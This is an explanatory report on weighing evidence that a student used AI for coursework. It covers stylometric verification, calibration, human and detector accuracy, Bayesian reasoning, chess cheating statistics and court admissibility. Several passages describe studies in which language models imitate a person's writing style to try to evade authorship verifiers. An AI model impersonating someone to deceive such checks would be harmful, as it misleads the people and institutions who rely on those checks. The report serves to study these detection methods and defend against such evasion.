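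Delta can give mixed results even on one of stylometry's famous successes. In 2013 stylometry helped identify J. K. Rowling as the author of a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) retested the case and found that some forms of Delta worked while others gave uncertain answers. The impostors method was right on all the texts.

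### The impostors method and neural verifiers

The impostors method tests whether a resemblance survives when the analyst changes what is compared:

1. The program picks a random set of features, such as words or letter sequences, and some texts by other people, the "impostors".
2. It checks whether the disputed text is closer to the student's known work or to the impostors' texts.
3. It repeats this many times with new random picks.

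In the basic version, the score is the share of rounds in which the student's work is closest, so 22 of 25 rounds gives 0.88. A resemblance that depends on one or two words disappears in rounds without those words.

A newer method, LambdaG, hides the topic by replacing most nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then compares how probable the remaining pattern is in the student's known writing and in other people's.

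Neural verifiers such as LUAR and STAR learn from many writers' texts to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The score measures how similar two lists are, and an analyst cannot easily tell which writing habits produced it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes another approach, in which a language model rewrites the text in a neutral style and the method then measures how much a sample of someone's writing helps the model predict the original wording.

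### Likelihood ratios and calibration

A score of 0.88 is not a probability that the student wrote the essay. The recommended way for forensic linguists to report such evidence is as a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the evidence if the student wrote the text / probability if someone else did

A ratio of 20 means that the observed resemblance is 20 times as probable if the student wrote the essay as if another person did, and a ratio of 1/20 is equally strong evidence for another person. To compare the student with a chatbot instead, the analyst would need to know what scores chatbot essays receive.

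Raw scores can greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) give LambdaG's scores as logarithms, so a score of 4 should mean a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Many scores were between 50 and 100, and one was above 3,300. They attribute this to LambdaG adding up the evidence word by word as if each word were independent, so a construction that someone uses ten times is wrongly counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

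Calibration corrects this. The analyst runs the method on many pairs of texts whose authorship is known, then fits a line:

log LR = α + β × score

If α were 0 and β were 0.02, a raw score of 50 would become a log LR of 1, or a ratio of 10. The analyst then checks the calibrated ratios on further pairs, usually with this measure:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

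A method that always gives a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1 and is useless. Lower is better, and a method that scores above 1 is misleading. Confident mistakes raise Cllr the most. If the two texts in a pair are by different people, a ratio of 1,000 adds about 10 to the second average's total, while a ratio of 1/1,000 adds almost nothing.

Results vary greatly between kinds of writing. With ordinary calibration, LambdaG's Cllr was 0.22 for chat logs, 0.52 for emails from the energy company Enron and 0.89 for academic papers. Barlow and colleagues invented simpler corrections, which lowered the figure for academic papers to 0.76 at best. Academic papers are the closest of the three to coursework, and LambdaG told their authors apart poorly.

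More text helps. On another set of work emails, the Cllr fell below 0.005 in some tests with at least 3,500 tokens of known writing. But that set had only 40 calibration problems, and in some other tests the result was worse than useless. The calibration texts should also resemble those in the case in genre, length and type of writer. A university may find such texts more easily than the police, since it holds many students' answers to the same assignments.

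### Why a change of style does not point to AI

In the Delta example, the disputed essay used "the" and "of" more often and "but" less often than the student's earlier work. A chatbot could cause that, but so could moving from a personal reflection to a lab report, because formal prose uses more nouns. A new topic brings new phrases, and a third-year student should write better than a first-year. Tutors and proofreaders also influence a text's style. Karr and colleagues note that people learning English may legitimately use AI to translate or polish their writing while the ideas remain their own.

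*Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity* (2026) presents stylometry as a way to find a second writer, human or machine, so a mismatch with the person's own writing does not by itself distinguish a chatbot from a paid ghostwriter.

*Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025) shows the limits of comparing work with a student's own writing. Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues trained a verifier on University of Melbourne students' writing, then tested whether it would reject texts that the named student had not written.

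| Text presented as the student's | Correctly rejected, short answers | Correctly rejected, long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Written by another student | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4's answer to the same question | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 imitating the student | 73.8% | 80.0% |

The short answers averaged 106 words and the long reports 1,007. On short answers, the verifier rejected GPT-4's work about as often as another student's, so a rejection was almost no help in telling the two apart.

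Oliveira and colleagues' overall scores imply that the verifier also rejected roughly 15 per cent of the short answers and more than 20 per cent of the long reports that students had written themselves. The long reports came from only 20 students, so those figures are rough, but a false positive rate anywhere near them would still be far too high for a misconduct case.

A tutor can make the comparison fairer by measuring how much other students' writing changed between the same two assignments. If most of the class's writing changed just as much, the change is not evidence against anyone.

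### Imitations and mixed texts

A student could try to defeat the comparison by giving a chatbot their old essays and asking it to copy the style. In the Melbourne test, the verifier rejected such imitations at least as often as ordinary GPT-4 answers.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o imitate private individuals' emails, text messages and tweets. They tested the imitations with six verifiers, including the impostors method, LambdaG, LUAR and STAR. The tweet test used 2,000 tokens of each person's known writing and 500 tokens of disputed text, and the other tests used similar amounts. Most of the likelihood ratios favoured a different author, and elaborate prompts did not consistently help the imitations pass. One older neural verifier gave mostly inconclusive results.

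The verifiers LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the real writers, so the verifiers may have been responding partly to signs of AI writing and partly to the absence of the person's habits.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate better. Mikros cites a Japanese study in which OpenAI's later o1 model wrote more like people than GPT-4o did. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5 on Reddit users. They gave the model only a username and a forum, asked it for two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written each comment.

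Opus 5.5 named the target from at least one imitation in 74 of the 166 cases where it rated the user as familiar and could already recognise their real comments. It did so in none of the 149 cases where neither was true. A well-known columnist may therefore be easier to imitate than a student, although a different verifier might not have attributed the imitations to their targets.

Texts that combine human and AI work are a separate problem. Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time, without any known samples for comparison, and asked them to judge separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. The table gives the results for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, on a sample of 860 documents.

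| Prose by | Ideas by | Right about the prose | Right about the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 100% | 100% |
| AI | AI | 96.5% | 89.2% |
| AI | Person | 81.2% | 99.3% |
| Person | AI | 100% | 98.0% |

The third row includes human drafts in which an AI changed only a few words, so some of those errors are disagreements about what counts as AI prose. The last row covers stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas, and its result may not apply to coursework. Other leading commercial models judged the ideas in those stories correctly only 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

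Asking a chatbot whether an AI wrote a text is easier to defend now than in May 2026, when many people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude about a prize entry. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that the best models now detect AI writing as well as that company's software. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human texts as AI-written, while the older GPT-4o did little better than guessing about the prose. A tutor who asks a chatbot for a verdict should therefore record exactly which model gave it.

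A model's reasons deserve less trust than its overall accuracy suggests. Opus 5.5 sometimes gave as a reason that a text must be human-written because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used this argument on AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80 to 35 per cent.

### How well people recognise AI writing

Most people cannot reliably recognise AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged personal profiles and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people gave AI-written and human-written news almost the same average ratings.

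Teachers do only slightly better. A review of such studies, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes 63 university lecturers who identified 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones, so they mistook about a third of the human texts for AI. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators judged four pieces each and got an average of 2.7 right, where guessing would give 2.

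Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five healthcare educators to give texts one of five labels, from "fully human" to "fully AI". The educators were right 19 per cent of the time, slightly below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. They labelled 13 of the 30 introductions that people had written before ChatGPT "fully AI".

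Markers who are not looking for AI-written work miss nearly all of it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, researchers secretly submitted AI-written exam answers, and markers flagged 6 per cent of them.

People who often write with chatbots can be much better at recognising AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing or editing judged 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them by AI. Their majority vote missed one AI article and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. By the rule of three, the panel's true false positive rate could still be about 2 per cent.

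Four people who did not write with chatbots judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57 per cent of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52 per cent of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They treated fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. The frequent users knew which particular words chatbots overused and that people make more grammatical mistakes.

The panel's result does not apply to its members individually. Each of the five wrongly flagged between 1 and 12 per cent of the human articles, and one missed all 30 AI articles in a batch that a chatbot had written to sound human. The human articles came from professional publications such as the *New York Times*, so the figures may not apply to student essays. To copy the method, a university would need several experienced readers who judge the essay separately, without knowing that a colleague suspects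 it.

Feedback helps people recognise AI text, but not enough to make an ordinary reader reliable. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, and asked which one a person had written. Participants who were told the right answer after each pair were correct 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who weren't. Judging a single essay is harder than choosing between two passages.

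The larger benefit of feedback was that it mostly corrected people's overconfidence. Without feedback, participants did worst when they were most certain, and were then wrong more than half the time. They tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. General instruction helps less than feedback. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an earlier study in which training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent.

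Tutors rarely find out whether their suspicions were right, because many are never resolved. A tutor who wants to rely on personal judgement could first take a blind test on essays of known origin, including honest work by second-language students, and give the panel the results.

### Giving the question to a chatbot

Many tutors type the assignment question into a chatbot and compare its answer with the suspect essay, as the graders did in *Yang v. Neprash*. This practice appears to have no published false positive rate. The comparison can mislead because any two competent answers to the same question resemble each other. A student and a chatbot asked about the causes of the First World War will probably both discuss alliances, militarism and the assassination in Sarajevo, perhaps in that order because the textbook does.

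A valid version of the test would compare the essay with honest students' answers as well:

1. Before comparing anything, the tutor chooses a measure of similarity, such as the share of the essay's four-word sequences that also appear in a chatbot's answer.
2. The tutor generates many answers, perhaps 50 from each of several chatbots, using differently worded requests and models that were available when the student wrote the essay.
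3. The tutor collects honest answers to the same question, from before ChatGPT or from supervised work.
4. Someone who does not know which essay is suspect scores all of them against the same chatbot answers.
5. That person also scores some new chatbot answers, to see how high an essay that really is AI-written would score.

Suppose that 40 of 100 new chatbot answers score at least as high as the suspect essay, but only 2 of 100 honest essays do. A score that high is about 20 times as common among AI answers. If 30 honest essays reach it instead of 2, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the resemblance is nearly worthless as evidence. Even if none of the 100 honest essays scores that high, the true rate among honest students could still be about 3 per cent.

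Tutors need to compare every essay with the same set of chatbot answers, because a larger set makes a close match more likely for any essay. A tutor who keeps generating answers until one resembles the suspect essay could probably find a match for an innocent student's essay in the same way.

One striking match between the work and a chatbot's answer proves little. Suppose a tutor could notice any of 200 features, such as an example, a heading or an unusual phrase, and each has a 1 per cent chance of matching by coincidence. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The tutor will remember the match and forget the other features that could have matched. A shared phrase may also come from a lecture slide or a website, so it is worth searching for its source. A shared factual mistake is stronger evidence, unless it also appears in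 the course materials.

It is hard to know which models to test. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could nearly always tell whether a story or article came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only 1 of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. So the essay's style may suggest which company's chatbot to test, but not which version. Companies also withdraw old models, so an accuser should generate the answers early and save them with the date, the model's name and the exact request.

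Finding no match does not clear the student either. The student may have uploaded lecture notes or asked for a particular argument, in which case the tutor's samples answer a different request. The student may also have rewritten the result.

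## Combining the evidence into a probability

A panel may have a detector's flag, a citation nobody can find and a full set of drafts, and these may point in different directions. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. In its odds form, the rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that an AI wrote the text before anyone considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A base rate of 10 per cent means prior odds of 1 to 9. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 10 to 1 give a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent.

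If a detector catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human text, a flag is 90 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one, so its likelihood ratio is 90. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the posterior odds that a flagged text is AI-written are 90 × 1/9, or 10 to 1. The table shows the same calculation as counts per 1,000 texts, along with two variations.

| Base rate | False positive rate | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written |
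|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 of 20 | 9.8 of 980 | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |

By the same rule, a clean result lowers the probability of delegation. This detector passes 10 per cent of AI texts and 99 per cent of human ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and cuts a 10 per cent probability to about 1 per cent. This calculation assumes the student did not disguise the text.

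### How strong the evidence has to be

Dividing the odds a tribunal wants by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio it needs. From a base rate of 10 per cent, the figures are:

| Probability to pass | Odds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | above 9 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | above 171 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | above 891 |

A flag worth 90 passes the first line but not the others. If a detector catches 90 per cent of AI text, its flag alone passes the 95 per cent line only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1 in 190 human texts, and the 99 per cent line only if it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 990. GPTZero's strictest label wrongly flagged between 1 and 3 in 1,000 of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays, so it could pass the 95 per cent line if it also caught 90 per cent of AI essays. Isley and colleagues could not measure what share of AI essays it caught, because they did not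 know which later applicants had used AI.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

When a detector flags only 1 per cent of human essays, the chance that a student wrote a flagged essay can still be much higher than 1 per cent. In the first two rows of the counts above, it is 9 per cent and 35 per cent. The 1 per cent is the chance of a flag if the student is innocent, but a tutor needs the chance that the student is innocent given the flag. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

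In *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, Cuellar (2025) describes a newer form of the mistake, which is to treat the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds. If an expert testifies that a flag is 90 times as likely for AI text as for human text, and the panel concludes that the odds are 90 to 1 that the student used AI, the panel has implicitly assumed a base rate of 50 per cent.

In one of Cuellar's examples, a thief is one of 200 people with red hair and brown eyes in a city of two million. The description is 10,000 times as likely to fit the thief as to fit a random resident. But if all we know about a man is that he fits the description, the chance that he is the thief is only about 1 in 200, because 199 other people fit it equally well.

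The best-known victim of the fallacy is Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two baby sons. An expert told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the chance of one cot death by itself, which assumes the deaths were independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that she was innocent, because mothers who kill two babies are also extremely rare. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003.

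The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a flag proves nothing because a university that checks 10,000 human essays will wrongly flag about 100 of them. A flag that raises the probability of AI use from 10 to 91 per cent is strong evidence, even if it isn't enough to convict.

Cuellar advises experts to report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the tribunal, which has heard the rest of the evidence. European forensic institutes also describe the ratio in words, calling 50 "moderate" support, 500 "moderately strong" and 5,000 "strong".

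### Screening a class and testing one suspect

Suppose a lecturer runs 300 essays through the same detector, and an AI wrote six of them. The detector will flag about five of the six and about three of the other 294. The chance of at least one false flag is 95 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁹⁴). The flag is the only evidence against each flagged student, so the probability that an AI wrote that student's essay is about 65 per cent.

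Now suppose the lecturer tests only one essay, because it contains a quotation that does not appear in the source. If the quotation has already raised the probability to 50 per cent, the same flag raises it to 99 per cent. A lecturer who screens everyone and then finds the false quotation reaches the same result. The result depends on having a second piece of evidence that was not bound to turn up. If a lecturer spends three hours looking for faults in a flagged essay, the same search would find something in most honest essays too. To judge how strongly those faults suggest AI use, the lecturer needs to spend three hours on some unflagged essays as well.

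### Choosing a base rate

Base rates can change quickly. HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) found that the share of UK undergraduates who put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025 and 12 per cent in 2026, so a figure two years old can be wrong by a factor of four. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports a higher rate in a pilot survey of students on an online computer science master's programme. There, 28 per cent of respondents said they had used AI to generate code when it was forbidden, though only about half of the students replied.

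A panel needs the share of essays that AI wrote, which can be much lower than the share of applicants who used it. In Isley and colleagues' data, 56 per cent of applicants in the 2025 admissions cycle submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence, even though the programme banned AI. In the two previous cycles, applicants with at least one such essay had an average of 2.32, out of at least five. If that average held in 2025, AI wrote at most about 26 per cent of the essays.

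A narrow allegation needs an even lower base rate. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which tests for students who blindly copy a particular AI assistant's answers throughout an exercise, uses base rates of 1 and 5 per cent and warns against deriving them directly from surveys of wider AI use. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, those base rates give a 48 or 83 per cent probability that a flagged student copied in this way.

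A university can also estimate the base rate from its own detector results:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false positive rate)

If the detector in the first example flags 99 of 1,000 essays, the estimate is (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 10 per cent. The estimate will be too low if students disguise their AI text well enough that the detector catches less than 90 per cent of it.

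### Whether a base rate is fair to the individual

A student can fairly object that a base rate describes other people, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is 50 per cent. Someone who goes straight from a likelihood ratio of 90 to odds of 90 to 1 has made that assumption. It is much harsher on an innocent student than a base rate of 10 per cent, because a lower base rate means that stronger evidence is needed to reach the same odds.

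A high base rate can make evidence unnecessary. In Isley and colleagues' data, 69.3 per cent of international applicants had at least one AI-written essay, against 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. On those figures alone, a panel could find on the balance of probabilities that any international applicant had used AI. This is the same problem as in the rodeo case, with nationality in place of the missing tickets. A panel should require evidence about the particular student and use the same base rate for everyone doing the assignment. This is somewhat less accurate on average, but nobody is more likely to be found guilty because of where they come from.

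The detector's error rate is also an average over many people. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a hypothetical case in which one student in ten writes so much like an AI that no detector can reliably tell their work from AI text. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI text would then have to flag at least 75 per cent of those students' honest essays. A flag on one of their essays would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.07, and the false positive rate across all students would be at least 7.5 per cent.

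Recent measurements suggest that such students are much rarer than one in ten, at least for the best detectors. If a detector catches 80 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags only 0.3 per cent of human essays, at most about 4 students in 1,000 can have their own writing flagged as often as AI text. The student in front of the panel might still be one of them. The panel can check by running the detector on work the student wrote under supervision. Several flags would show that the detector is useless for this student. A clean result is less informative, because even ten clean essays are consistent with a false positive rate of up to 26 per cent.

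### When two results are partly the same evidence

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether a human or an AI wrote the work. For example, if two detectors check a set of human-written essays, the second must be no more likely to flag the essays that the first wrongly flagged than to flag the rest.

AI detectors' errors can be far from independent. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays and found an average false positive rate of 61.3 per cent. If the errors were independent, all seven detectors would be expected to flag at most 0.613⁷ of the essays, or about three. (This is a maximum because, for a given average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal.) They jointly flagged 18. Two essays were flagged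 by none of them, where independence predicts at most 0.1. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others, so the detectors were largely reacting to the same predictable wording.

Agreement between detectors is much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. All seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of 91 human essays, so even if they always caught AI text, a unanimous AI verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5. Treating their errors as independent would have put it at about 31.

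Newer detectors may be more independent in their false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested pairs of them and found that their errors on human text were independent, while their misses on AI text were moderately correlated. The exception was a pair from the same developer, in which Pangram 4 missed 36 per cent of the AI texts that the developer's open model had missed, but only 4 per cent of those it had caught. A second clean result from the same company is therefore much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than it appears. The study used web pages, so a university would need to repeat the test on essays before multiplying two detectors' ratios.

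Different kinds of evidence can overlap too. A student who starts writing more formally may both trigger a detector and depart from their earlier style. The weight of the style shift therefore depends on how common such shifts are *among honest students whose essays the detector has flagged*.

### A worked case

In an invented case, a second-year student submits an essay, and a detector flags it. The essay cites a conference paper that nobody can find, though nobody has shown that the paper does not exist. The style is more formal than in the student's earlier work. The version history shows that the text was typed over several evenings, with many revisions and no large pastes.

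The allegation is that an AI generated the essay. The detector's figures are in line with published tests. The figures for the other three items are guesses, because there appear to be no published likelihood ratios for them.

| Evidence | Chance if an AI wrote it | Chance if the student did | Likelihood ratio (range) | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (2–20%) | – | – | – | 10% |
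| Detector flag | 90% | 1% | 90 (18–300) | 91% |
| Citation nobody can find | 20% | 4% | 5 (2–15) | 98% |
| Style shift, given the flag | 60% | 40% | 1.5 (1–3) | 99% |
| Clean version history | 8% | 80% | 0.1 (0.05–0.5) | 88% |

The version history favours the student because someone with a finished AI essay would have to retype it slowly and invent some revisions to produce a similar history. This evidence lowers the odds that AI wrote the essay from 75:1 to 7.5:1.

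Treating the style shift as independent of the detector's flag would exaggerate its weight as evidence. Suppose that 15 per cent of all honest students show a shift like this one, but that the figure is 40 per cent among honest students whose essays the detector flags. An analyst who used the 15 per cent figure would give the shift a ratio of 4 instead of 1.5, which would raise the final probability to 95 per cent without any new evidence.

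The next table shows the result when one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay put.

| Input changed | End that favours the student | End that counts against the student |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 58% | 94% |
| Detector flag | 60% | 96% |
| Citation | 75% | 96% |
| Style shift | 83% | 94% |
| Version history | 79% | 97% |
| All five together | 4% | over 99.9% |

On the central figures, the case meets the civil standard. No single change brings the probability below 50 per cent, but two together can. With a base rate of 2 per cent and a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human essays, it falls to 22 per cent. The case does not meet the criminal standard if that means 95 per cent or more. Some of the judges polled in *Fatico* would have accepted 88 per cent as proof beyond reasonable doubt, but probably not on figures this uncertain.

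The calculation also covers only AI-written and unaided essays, but the student may have written a draft and had an AI polish it. Such an essay could well trigger the detector and show a change of style, and its version history might still be clean. Suppose that 10 per cent of essays are AI-written, 10 per cent are polished and 80 per cent are unaided. Suppose also that the detector flags 40 per cent of polished essays, roughly as GPTZero did with Karr and colleagues' edited abstracts, and that half of polished essays have a clean history. Finally, suppose that their citations resemble those of unaided essays and their style resembles that of AI-written ones. The probabilities then become 60 per cent AI-written, 33 per cent polished and 7 per cent unaided.

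So there is strong evidence that the student had help, but much weaker evidence that an AI wrote the work. If the course allows polishing, the university has to prove that an AI wrote it.

The tables also show what to investigate next. If the student produces the missing conference paper, the citation no longer counts against them, and the probability in the simpler calculation falls from 88 to 60 per cent. If a replay of the version history shows steady typing with few real revisions, the history helps the student much less, and the probability rises towards 99 per cent. Either inquiry is more useful than running a second detector.

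### How chess measures outside help

Chess has dealt with a similar problem for longer. A phone can run a program that plays better than the world champion, and a player who secretly consults such a program may leave no trace except the moves. FIDE currently approves only one statistical method for detecting this kind of cheating, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master.

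Regan's model estimates, for each position, the probability r that an honest player with a given rating would choose the program's favourite move. The test then compares the expected number of matches with the actual number. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) gives the formula:

z = (Σm − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r)

Here m is 1 if the player chose the program's move and 0 if not. Suppose a player faces 200 positions, each with an r of 0.5. The expected number of matches is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If the player makes 130 matches, z is 4.24, which an honest player would reach about once in 90,000 such performances.

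The positions matter because some have only one sensible move, which any strong player will find. During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topolov's manager pointed out that 78 per cent of Vladimir Kramnik's moves matched a program called Fritz 9. Most of the 32 moves in question were forced, according to *Motivation*, the FIDE Ethics Commission's 2018 written reasons in two later cases. FIDE punished Topolov and his manager for an unsubstantiated accusation.

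Regan's full test combines three measures of this kind and adjusts the result because a player's successive moves are not independent. A quicker screening test comes first, to show arbiters whom to watch, but it is not meant for judging guilt. *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025) gives an honest player a 1-in-750 chance of reaching a screening score of 65, so one or two should reach it at a tournament as large as the Chess Olympiad. The full test often finds that a player with a high screening score faced unusually forcing positions.

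### How FIDE combines the score with other evidence

The thresholds in FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) depend on where the game took place and what other evidence there is.

| Situation | z-score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Online, no other evidence | Above 4.25 | Presumption of cheating |
| Over the board, no other evidence | Above 5.00 | Presumption of cheating |
| Other evidence available | 2.50 or higher | May support the case |

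The first two thresholds differ because cheating is more common online. Regan estimates that about 1 player in 50 cheats online, but only about 1 in 10,000 in person. Honest players exceed the online threshold of 4.25 about once in 94,000 performances and the in-person threshold of 5.00 about once in 3.5 million. If every cheat exceeded the relevant threshold, the posterior odds of cheating would be roughly 1,900 to 1 online and 350 to 1 in person. FIDE's own estimate for online play is about 1,000 to 1. A player who exceeds the threshold then has to rebut the presumption of cheating, whereas an English university keeps the burden of proof however high a detector's score is.

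A score of 2.50 is far weaker evidence. About 1 in 160 honest performances reaches it, so in person it would raise the probability of cheating from 0.01 per cent to less than 2 per cent, and nearly all the proof would have to come from other evidence.

The first case in which the Ethics Commission used the method shows how statistics and observed behavior combine. At a Spanish tournament in 2014, Ivan Tetimov kept his thumb over his left ear for the last two hours of a game. He let the arbiter inspect his right ear but not his left. His combined z-score was about 4.5. The commission found his behavior suspicious but held that it might have had to acquit him without the statistics. It banned him for two years.

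The written reasons report Regan's view that the likelihood of fair play was below 1 in 300,000, although they also warn against confusing the rarity of a score with the chance of innocence. That figure is how often an honest player would score so highly. If the base rate of cheating is 1 in 10,000, the score alone gives odds of at most 30 to 1 that the player cheated, or 97 per cent. If the behaviour with the ear was 20 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest player (an invented figure), the maximum odds rise to 600 to 1.

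Regan ran the test with four chess programs. Three gave scores between 4.5 and 4.7, but the fourth gave 3.0, and with that score the same calculation gives a probability of only about 60 per cent. All four programs analysed essentially the same moves, so their scores were no more independent than those of four AI detectors run on one essay.

### Kramnik's accusation against Nakamura

In 2023 Kramnik questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast online chess, scored 45.5 points from 46 games. Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, accused Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy. They used the players' ratings to put Nakamura's chance of winning each game at 89 per cent, and so the chance of 45 wins in 46 games at 2.9 per cent. They assumed that a cheat would certainly achieve such a run. The probability that Nakamura was innocent was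 still 99.6 per cent with a base rate of about 1 cheat in 10,000, and 93.5 per cent with 1 in 500.

Nakamura's defence was that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues rejected this on the principle that a player's reasons for stopping do not change what can be concluded from the data, but choosing the most striking run is different from deciding when to stop. A set of 3,500 games contains 76 separate runs of 46. If the opponents were about equally weak throughout, chance alone should produce roughly two runs as good as the one Kramnik picked. The same problem arises when a tutor searches three years of a student's work for the one essay that looks most like a chatbot's.

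Chess has three advantages over essay marking: every player has a rating, the program gives a value to each possible move, and Regan could train and check the model on hundreds of thousands of games. Even so, FIDE dismisses a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it is based only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing better than their rating suggests, and a tutor who suspects a student only because an essay is unexpectedly good has no stronger case.

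## Getting the evidence admitted in court

Chess players accept FIDE's rules, and with them Regan's statistics, when they enter a tournament. No such agreement covers an AI-text detector in court, so a judge may first have to decide whether to allow its score as evidence, which lawyers call admissibility. How much the evidence should count once admitted is a separate question, called weight.

The distinction matters most in a jury trial, because the judge can keep the jurors from seeing a score such as "98% AI". A judge sitting alone must see the score to rule on it, and may admit it but give it little weight.

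University panels and arbitrators mostly do not apply the rules of evidence. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, arbitrators decide whether to follow strict rules, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The strict rules also do not apply in English employment tribunals or small claims hearings. A client who wants £1,500 back for a chatbot-written article would normally bring a small claim, but would still need the court's permission to use an expert.

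A court that reviews a panel's decision does not rule on admissibility. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* reports that Turnitin gave Newby's essay at Adelphi a score of 100%, but the New York court was reviewing the university's decision, so it did not have to decide whether a jury could see the score.

### Rule 702, *Daubert* and *Frye*

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert witnesses in US federal courts. The party offering the expert, called the proponent, must show that it is more likely than not that:

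1. the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from 2023. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight. Furman is the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules.

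Courts start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) when they judge whether a method is reliable. In that case, the Supreme Court listed five factors to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended this approach to experts of every kind and stressed that the factors are flexible, so a method can do badly on one of them and still be admissible.

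Some states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois, use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which excluded the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, the central question is whether specialists generally accept the method, so a low error rate does not help much if they do not yet accept it. In *Weber*, the New York trust case, the judge also held that AI-generated evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing before being admitted. Most commercial detectors are themselves AI systems, so by that reasoning their scores would need a hearing too. But *Weber* is a trial court's decision and does not bind other judges.

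### Applying the factors to a commercial detector

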